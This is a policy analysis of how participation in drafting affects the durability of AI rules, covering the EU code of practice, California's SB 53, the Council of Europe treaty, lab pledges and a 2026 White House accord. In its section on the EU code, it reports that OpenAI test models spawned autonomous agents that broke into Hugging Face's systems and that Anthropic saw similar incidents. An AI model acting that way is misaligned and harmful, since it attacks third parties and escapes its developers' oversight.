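Nilsson found a large benefit from including more groups, while Coglianese found almost none. One likely reason is that they compared different things. In many of the agreements Nilsson used for comparison, civil society may have had no formal role at all. The groups affected by an ordinary EPA rule can already comment on it and can sue if the agency ignores the law, so Coglianese tested what a drafting seat adds to consultation. Quite possibly, being heard at all makes a large difference and moving from consultation to a drafting seat adds little.

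The two also measured different failures, a return to war and a lawsuit. War is extremely harmful to the parties, so a modest improvement in trust might be enough to prevent its return. A lawsuit costs a large company little, and some groups file one just to meet a deadline while they keep talking to the agency. Several of the negotiated rules survived their lawsuits with only technical changes, and those changes wouldn't count against the rules' durability as defined here.

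Selection could also explain some of the difference. USIP's *Understanding Resistance to Inclusive Peace Processes* examined 30 negotiations and found that political leaders were the most common source of resistance to including others. If leaders allow wide participation mainly where they feel secure, Nilsson's study could exaggerate the benefits of participation, just as fair talks may look more effective than they are if they tend to happen in easier conflicts.

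Agencies also chose easier cases to negotiate. The EPA looked for rules that affected few parties and didn't require anyone to give up a fundamental value, and it avoided negotiating its broadest programmes. These choices should have favoured negotiation, which makes the lack of any clear saving more striking. Coglianese also checked whether the negotiated rules were unusually important, since important rules might attract more lawsuits. A third of them were major rules, compared with 29% of the significant rules in the earlier study of timing, so importance explains little of the litigation.

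Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best with a moderate number of easily identified parties whose interests are clear and in conflict. They praise talks in Maine in the 1990s in which a paper company, environmental groups and regulators agreed on conditions for relicensing four dams. They are more critical of talks on national education standards, where negotiators were supposed to speak for businesses, migrant children and private schools, among others. Several organisations sued over who got onto one of the negotiating committees. Talks on how labs report one kind of incident would resemble the dam talks, and talks on a general code for frontier AI would be closer to the education ones.

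The kind of power an added group has after the signing probably matters too. Peace depends on the cooperation of many people in towns and villages whom religious leaders and women's groups can reach, so these groups can make an agreement work or quietly let it fail, even if they had no veto in the talks. Among the parties to AI rules, businesses that use AI come closest to this position, because a duty to report incidents will achieve little if they don't tell anyone when a model fails. A privacy charity has much less cooperation to withhold. The peace research therefore supports including businesses that use AI more than it supports including the charity, whose claim to a seat rests more on whom the rule affects.

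Finally, an excluded group can do more damage if it has a legal way to challenge the rule. Oil companies, carmakers and environmental groups supported the EPA's petrol rule. Venezuela and Brazil, which had no seats, complained to the World Trade Organization that it discriminated against foreign refiners. They won, and the EPA had to revise the rule. Drafters of a binding AI law therefore have reason to ask early who could challenge it in court. A voluntary pledge usually gives outsiders much less to challenge, so it can survive even if nearly everyone it affects was left out of the drafting.

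## AI rules drafted with wide consultation: the EU code of practice and California's frontier law

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice involved far more people than American negotiated rulemaking does, but 13 experts wrote the text and most of the roughly 1,000 participants could only comment. California's governor vetoed a demanding bill on frontier models in 2024, asked academics for advice, and signed a milder bill a year later. Companies and governments have put pressure on both rules, so there is already some evidence of how well they withstand it.

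### Drafting the EU code

Article 56 of the AI Act gave neither labs nor other groups a right to take part in drafting the code. Under the text reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the AI Office "may invite" labs to take part, and other groups "may support the process". Padova and Thess argued in their IAPP article that the Act gives labs a stronger claim to take part than other groups. The AI Office must also aim for a code that takes account of the needs of everyone with an interest, including the people AI affects, but this requirement concerns the code's content, and no group is given a way to enforce it.

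The AI Office held an opening session on 30 September 2024 and divided the participants into four working groups on subjects ranging from copyright to risk management. The drafting then took more than nine months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop between labs and the chairs |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
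| Spring 2025 | Only workshop for civil society |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission judges the code adequate |

The labs met the chairs of the EU code three weeks before the first draft came out, while civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights organisation, recalled officials saying there that only minor changes were still possible.

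Ordinary participants had little contact with the drafters. According to MediaLaws, they could answer online polls, fill in a questionnaire, submit written questions, or apply for one of about ten speaking slots at each meeting. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, participants described meetings where they could not unmute themselves or type comments, and could only react with emojis and vote on each other's questions. The deadline for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before participants had received the document under discussion.

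### Two complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their complaint on confidential lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous. They found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list for the labs' workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to them. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but sources said it never did.

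Industry had the opposite complaint. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers, a point Padova and Thess had already made with their figure of 4%.

Both complaints can be accurate, because they describe the same few dozen companies. If 15 firms were nearly half of the invited providers, a little over 30 were invited, and 4% of 1,000 participants is 40. The chairs decided what to write and participants didn't vote on it, so time with the chairs mattered more than a group's share of participants, and the labs clearly got more of that time.

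The labs' advantage seems to have grown towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected that a few leading American companies had received exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, and Oueslati works for The Future Society, which took part in the process. After publication, several members of the European Parliament alleged in a letter that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament was not consulted on significant changes (quoted in Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

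Both sides worried about the role of the outside consultants supporting the AI Office. Padova and Thess warned in November 2024 that the consultants should not screen participants' comments. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources later said that the consultants had reviewed or summarised written comments, and the investigation found that all three consultancies had ties to model providers. One of them, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported in June that the campaigners had taken the matter to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted thought the ties could be a political problem but were not automatically a conflict of interest.

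The drafts moved in the labs' direction, though unequal access doesn't prove that the labs changed the text. The second draft would have banned uses of a model that infringe copyright, while the third asked labs only for "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output. Civil society groups then had to choose between leaving and having their names attached to a text they disliked. Reporters Without Borders left, but others stayed because they feared that the minimum standards would fall further without them. When the code appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders". Critics of consultation that gives participants no power expect organisers to claim this kind of endorsement.

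### What happened to fundamental rights and child protection

The dispute over large-scale illegal discrimination shows most clearly who had influence over the code. The code requires labs with the most advanced models to look for and reduce "systemic" risks, so its effect depends heavily on which risks count as systemic. The second draft separated these risks, such as loss of human oversight, from additional risks that labs could consider, and it still had discrimination on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move it to the optional list, and the third draft did so.

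The third draft also left other risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent in an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from organisations and researchers to Virkkunen, answered three arguments for this change.

| Argument for the third draft | Reply in the letter |
|---|---|
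| Compliance is easier if the code follows safety frameworks that many labs already use | All but one of those frameworks fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material |
| These risks arise in finished products, so the companies that build the products should handle them | The AI Act makes model providers assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties others have |
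| A systemic risk has to come from a model's high-impact capabilities | The Act also covers risks that are significant because of a model's reach or foreseeable effects |

On the third point, both sides can cite the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, but the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things such a risk can harm. Legislators who negotiated the Act supported the letter's reading. Their support carries some weight, though courts interpret the text of a law rather than what legislators later say they meant.

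The final code partly reversed this. It requires labs to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For anything else, including threats to fundamental rights, a lab must now follow a process to decide whether its model poses a systemic risk, though the decision is still largely its own. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, said that members of Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. He also joined the letter accusing the Commission of allowing late changes that weakened risk assessment.

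This partial recovery is some evidence that participation helped, since civil society groups had argued for it throughout. But by then they had powerful allies in Parliament, whose members can question the Commission, amend its future proposals and set up a committee to monitor the Act, as they did.

The EU later addressed child protection outside the code. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images, and possible child abuse material, from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. In June the EU banned AI systems that generate such material, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban also covers providers that lack adequate safeguards against it, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). It doesn't include the letter's proposed requirement that labs investigate the risk in advance, but unlike the code's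 appendix, it is legally binding. The Grok scandal probably did more to bring about the ban than the working groups did.

### How the code has lasted

| Measure | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | The July 2025 text was still the current version in September 2026 | Yes |
| Parties still in | No major lab has left; Meta never joined and xAI joined in part | Mostly |
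| Obligations met | The AI Office is still collecting and checking information | Unknown |
| Content kept | No sign of a revision | Yes, so far |
| Not replaced | European standards are not due before August 2027 | Too early to say |

Over 25 companies, none of them Chinese developers, had signed by the start of August 2025, according to TechInformed. Meta refused, saying that Europe was on the wrong path. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". The European Commission's list had 28 full signatories in its April 2026 version but 21 by September, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission gave no reason for the change. The fall matters much less than it seems, because the eight names dropped from the list were little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute, while Amazon,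 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all remained and one new company joined.

Their loyalty to the code is weak evidence that they thought the drafting was fair, because a lab that leaves still has to obey the AI Act and must show in some other way that it complies, which takes more work. Meta's refusal to sign is also evidence against the idea that access wins consent, since Meta was invited to the labs' workshops. It announced its refusal in February 2025, months before anyone had seen the final text.

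Compliance became easier to test on 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to investigate labs and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Virkkunen later told the German news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms.

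In July, two OpenAI models being tested produced more than 700 autonomous agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Anthropic reported similar events in its own tests. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen said that the labs had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and that companies did not always know what their agents were doing. She said investigations were a possible next step.

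A lab can follow every required procedure and still lose control of a model, so an incident doesn't prove that the lab broke the code. But incidents do show why compliance is hard to verify from outside. An open letter in November, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what labs declare about themselves. It asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims and to enforce the code fully.

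The letter's organisers included The Future Society and Pour Demain, a think tank. Both had taken part in drafting the code and had signed the earlier letter against its third draft. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe had also signed that earlier letter, and its deputy director now co-chairs the AI Act's advisory forum. These groups lost part of the argument but came back to defend the result, as supporters of fair representation would predict. Reporters Without Borders left before the end, so the prediction doesn't hold for every group. Nobody has yet made a serious attempt to weaken the code, so we don't know whether its defenders could stop one.

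### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act itself has changed more than the code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. On 16 June 2026 Parliament approved the part on AI by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. National governments adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the rules it postponed were due to apply.

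| Subject | Change |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, education or policing | Delayed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Largely left to separate product rules |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | Extra time until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
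| Sexual images without consent and child abuse material | New ban from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | No delay |
| The AI Office | Wider supervision of AI systems, with inspections and daily penalties |

Supporters of the delay worried that neither companies nor regulators were ready, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). They had a point, since the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, partly because of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. But postponing a duty for 16 months still removes content from the rules, even if the reason is good. The exclusion of machinery, which Siemens had asked for, is harder to excuse as a matter of timing.

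The duties on frontier labs survived the Omnibus even though the labs and the American government had both opposed them. In 2025 companies had pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement of the Act. The American mission to the EU had written that the code was too burdensome and suggested pausing the Act, according to press reports cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. The break-in at Hugging Face can't explain the duties' survival, because Parliament had already voted when it happened.

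One plausible reason is that the code was finished. By June 2026 the rules for general-purpose models had applied for ten months, and most major labs had signed a text explaining how to follow them, so nobody could argue that guidance was missing. The high-risk rules had no such text. If that is the reason, the drafting process helped protect the rules mainly by producing a usable text almost on time. A smaller group of experts might have done the same, or done it sooner.

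LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals with technology companies' positions to show the companies' influence. Such a comparison can reveal that the companies got what they wanted, but it can't rule out that the Commission, which had made competitiveness a priority, wanted the same thing.

### Ireland in the chair

The rest of the Omnibus, on data protection, privacy and the reporting of cyber incidents, is still under negotiation. Its most disputed clause would let companies use personal data to train and run AI on the basis of their own "legitimate interest", without asking people for consent. Member states removed the clause from the main text in June 2026. In September the privacy group noyb obtained a draft that put it back, according to The Brussels Times.

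Ireland wrote that draft. On 1 July it took over the rotating presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate. The presidency chairs the talks and proposes compromise texts, so its holder has both a say in the decision and the most useful role in drafting. More than 50 academics had asked Ireland to step aside from digital and tax matters because of its ties to technology companies. Two firms, thought to be Apple and Microsoft, paid almost 40% of Irish corporate tax in 2024, or about €11 billion.

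Critics had further objections in October, when Ireland held an AI summit in Dublin. Carolan (2026), in *At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, counted 37 of 45 speaking slots for companies and business groups, and none for civil society organisations or academics. The only trade unionist joined the programme after Irish unions complained, and shared a ten-minute slot with an employers' group. The summit produced no law, so its speaker list is weaker evidence of influence than the draft.

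The Irish presidency replied that it was acting "with complete impartiality". Barry Colfer, of a Dublin research institute, argued that Ireland takes the role of honest broker seriously and that its views reflect a real division within the EU. Other governments supported the text, and on 21 October the Council agreed a position that would open personal data to AI training (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Ireland could not have achieved that alone, but it could decide to bring back for discussion a clause its counterparts had dropped.

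Governments adopted the delays to the AI Act two days before the Irish presidency began, so the presidency isn't responsible for them. The data clause is not yet law. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* notes that Parliament has yet to agree its position and that centre-left members have so far wanted to keep the existing rules. Talks between Parliament and the Council can start only once Parliament has agreed its position.

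### California's two bills

California enacted a frontier AI law exactly one year after its governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed that bill in 2024 to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It went through ordinary public hearings, and companies, academics and campaigners wrote to legislators about it. In August, partly in response to criticism from Anthropic, legislators dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm.

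These concessions led Anthropic to write that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though it did not fully endorse the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting.

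Newsom then asked three academic leaders for advice: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June. Unions, campaigners and companies could comment on the draft but did not help write it. In this respect the process resembled the EU's on a smaller scale.

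The report recommended more transparency, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener rewrote a new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one | Publish and follow one, for labs with revenue over $500 million |
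| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Maximum penalty | A share of the cost of training the model, starting at 10% | $1 million per violation |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI did not, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat labs that had signed the EU code as meeting California's requirements. OpenAI was thus using the European code, which American labs had criticised as excessive, to argue against separate state rules. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI and Meta welcomed it in measured terms.

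The second bill's weaker content best explains why labs and the governor accepted it. A $1 million penalty is small for a lab that spends billions of dollars on training, and most leading labs already published safety frameworks. The working group may have helped by giving Newsom an expert basis for signing a bill from the senator whose earlier one he had rejected. But as critics of seats without power would have predicted, the group could not protect the most demanding part of its advice. In September 2025, legislators removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits but kept whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which burden the labs much less.

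### Federal attempts to override state laws

The law's main opponents after that were in Washington. Even before Newsom signed it, the House of Representatives had passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

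On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. Trump also threatened in the order to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so the administration needs a court to strike them down or Congress to override them. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after the order.

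SB 53's survival in 2025 had little to do with who had advised on it. The groups that helped shape the law were one part of a much larger coalition against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. Governors and attorneys general from both parties defended their states' right to legislate, and child-safety groups and musicians' representatives opposed the ban for reasons unrelated to frontier models. Many of these opponents would have fought it even if California had not convened a working group.

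Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times cites and Uuk summarises. That should make it harder for the president to get Congress to simply cancel the states' rules. Virkkunen told reporters in November that several American states were investigating the labs' recent incidents, so state regulators do not seem to have retreated.

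### Outside testing in Brussels and Sacramento

The most informative difference between the two cases is outside testing. California's legislators dropped the requirement, but the EU code requires labs with the most advanced models to have independent experts evaluate them. A lab is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Even with these exceptions, the duty could be expensive and delay a release, but American labs still signed the code. A participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had resisted external evaluation during the drafting, though less fiercely than it resisted the copyright rules.

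The labs' alternatives can explain the difference, but the participation of civil society groups and academics can't, because they wanted outside testing in both places. In Europe, labs that refused to sign would still have been under a binding law, and Article 56 allowed the Commission to write its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by August 2025. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to remember this and not to treat the labs' signatures as the measure of success. In California, without a bill that Newsom would sign, the labs would have faced no state law of this kind.

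Two cases can't settle the question, since the EU and California differ in many other ways. But outside testing is the closest either case comes to a burdensome duty that survived the labs' opposition, and a public authority with a credible alternative backed it. In August 2026 the AI Office asked the labs how they had been using external experts, and in November it was still analysing their replies.

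## AI rules agreed in small groups: a treaty, company pledges and the Paris Call

Governments and labs have agreed on other AI rules in much smaller groups. A small group can focus on terms that every member will accept, which should help its rules last if rules last when those able to break them consent. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, began with observers in the room and later excluded them.

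### A treaty whose drafters closed the door

The convention commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. An expert committee began preparatory work in 2019. In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes recall that civil society observers attended all the committee's meetings for two years, made suggestions and worked with national delegations. The observers didn't get everything they hoped for, but they thought the committee's final report was a good basis for a treaty.

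A new committee took over the treaty negotiations in 2022. In January 2023 it moved the drafting into a group open only to the EU and to states that might join the treaty, as the United States had asked. Hickok and her co-authors, writing that month, blamed "non-Member States" for the move without naming any.

They suggested two other causes. The negotiators had taken the 2001 Cybercrime Convention, a treaty on police cooperation, as their model, although civil society had helped shape a more recent update of the Council's privacy convention. The European Commission had also told its delegates to slow the talks until the EU finished its AI Act. Many delegations then consisted of officials with economic responsibilities, who knew the Act, rather than human rights specialists.

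Observers stayed in the full committee, where they could comment on the drafting group's work, and the committee published several drafts. But observers no longer heard which state had asked for a change, so they couldn't easily tell whom to persuade. When ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* still listed civil society and academia among those who had worked on it, alongside 57 states and the EU.

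The text changed substantially during the closed negotiations. A draft from January 2023 covered both public bodies and private companies. The final version requires states to apply the obligations to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including a lab that sells its own chatbot, each state may either apply the obligations or address the risks through other measures. States may also exempt activities that protect national security, as long as these respect international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence. Civil society groups had urged the negotiators to cover national security. They might have lost that argument in open negotiations too, since observers never had a vote.

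The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Wahl reports in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* that sixteen countries and the EU signed in the first year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia and Albania have signed since, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. But a signature only signals support, and the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members.

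The European Parliament approved the treaty by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту*. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU had ratified it on 15 May 2026. In September the EU was still the only party to have ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. Because the EU also acts for its own members on this subject, those three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 other member states.

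Ratification of the AI convention is not yet unusually slow. The Cybercrime Convention needed the same number of ratifications and took two years and seven months to enter into force. To match that pace, the AI convention would need four more ratifications by the end of 2026.

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). If the negotiators kept outsiders out of the drafting to keep the United States involved, they got its signature, but Trump seems unlikely to ratify. Britain signed the same day and had not ratified by September either, so American politics can't fully explain the lack of ratifications.

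The lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls the convention "expressive hard law". Governments get credit for supporting a binding treaty as soon as they sign it, although signing also obliges them not to defeat its purpose. Ratification would add real obligations and create a conference of the parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations about compliance. But Jimoh's account suggests that governments already got most of what they wanted by signing.

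### Promises that labs can change

Company pledges need no ratification, so they can start sooner than a treaty. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included having people inside and outside the company test models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies intended to keep these promises until laws covered much the same issues.

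Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A low score means that outsiders couldn't check what a company did, but it doesn't prove that the company broke its commitment, because it might have protected its weights well without publishing anything about it.

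The change of government in 2025 put the pledge at risk, though nobody formally ended it. That March, Anthropic removed a reference to the promises from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had no part in the pledge, noticed the removal and got Anthropic to say publicly that it still stood by the promises, though this statement required very little of the company.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each would publish a safety framework defining the levels of risk it considered intolerable. It would not develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below those levels.

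By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were missing from its list, but the leading American labs were all on it. xAI brought a draft to the Paris summit but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety information about the model.

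Some labs that published frameworks later loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. In May 2025, shortly before releasing a model that required stricter security, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude theft by some employees with access to the systems that handle its model weights.

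Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment, made in 2023, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It replaced the commitment with published safety goals, regular risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry.

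This case challenges the view that rules last when those able to break them agree to them. Anthropic wrote the promise voluntarily and could have chosen easier terms. But defenders of that view can reply that a rule has to stay in a party's interest after it signs, and that a promise to stop alone puts a company at a greater disadvantage as rivals speed up. Anthropic's own explanation supports this reply. Involving more people in writing the promise would probably not have saved it, unless someone outside the company had gained the power to block the change.

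The decision is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic and the other companies made in Seoul not to build a model whose risks they couldn't contain. That promise did not depend on what their rivals did.

The promise to publish a framework has lasted better. SB 53 and the EU code have replaced part of the Seoul pledge with something stronger, which counts in the pledge's favour. But SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the lab, which may change it if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

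### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 followed the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases, and Meta had disclosed an incident during tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, met the executives at the White House. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang, Musk (whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX) and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai signed with the president, but the leaders of Microsoft and Amazon did not.

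The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises four things:

1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the company must also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
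2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. It will set up an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The auditors' reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four steps requires a lab to publish them. The accord also sets no level of risk at which a lab must stop, although most of its signatories had promised in Seoul to define one. It is weaker than earlier pledges on both points but goes further on auditing. The 2023 promises covered outside tests of models but not outside checks on a company's whole system of controls.

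Trump compared his "morally binding" accord to a constitution, according to NDTV Profit. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) notes that the accord is not legally enforceable. No court can therefore order a company to hire an auditor because of it. But a lab that claimed to have passed an audit it never commissioned could still be sued, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers or investors.

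The signatories also described the accord differently. Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than companies assessing only their own. Zuckerberg presented it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Amodei said the mechanism for dealing with the risks was still under discussion. If the signatories disagree about who checks compliance, it will be hard to tell later whether a company has broken the accord.

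AP reports that Trump suggested about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he planned to consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. That would let the companies influence who supervises them. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, called the president unserious about AI's risks.

It will also be difficult to know what the accord achieved, because a lab that behaves well in 2027 may be continuing what it did before it signed. The day before the lunch, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a planned model, Astra 6.1, because internal tests had found that it did not meet safety standards. METR had examined risks inside four of the six companies earlier in the year.

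### Antitrust law and the labs' own regulator

Competitors take a legal risk when they agree on how to behave, because American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to hire auditors is probably safe, since each lab can still build and sell what it likes, but an agreement to slow down is riskier because it would limit what customers can buy. The accord's signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and discussion of safe testing could easily turn to release dates.

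The president's signature does not exempt them, and the Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several of them, so they have good reason to be careful about what they discuss.

The same problem affects the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing and incident reporting, and certify outside auditors. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July, a US-led body that could vet frontier models and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*).

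Both plans borrow from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | The SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties | None planned |
| Membership | Federal law makes most brokers who deal with the public join | Three labs are planning it, and no law makes others join |
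| Board | Members from outside the industry must outnumber those from within it | Unknown |
| Penalties | It can fine, suspend or expel a firm | Unknown |

The labs have considered several well-known figures for chief executive of the new body but have not announced who would sit on its board. If the body certifies the auditors that the White House accord calls for, and the three labs control the board, they could decide who is fit to audit them and their competitors. A majority of outsiders on the board, as at FINRA, would reduce that risk, although the labs could still influence who those outsiders are.

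In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body of this kind, and argued that early design choices would decide whether it worked. Stan reports that the labs did want federal oversight at first. Their plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

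They may have wanted a supervisor partly for their own protection. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their telephone links to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange from a lawsuit over fixed commissions because the SEC supervised them, even though price-fixing is normally illegal. A standards authority with no public supervisor would be closer to the exchange's position in 1963, especially if it refused to certify an auditor or a rival lab without a fair hearing.

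Wider representation could also help the labs in court. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from antitrust claims, including a way to limit damages to the actual loss, but only if their procedures are open, balance different interests and include a right of appeal. Although the law doesn't protect the companies that take part, it gives the three labs a selfish reason to offer seats to smaller developers and to businesses that use AI.

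### The same governments with and without the labs

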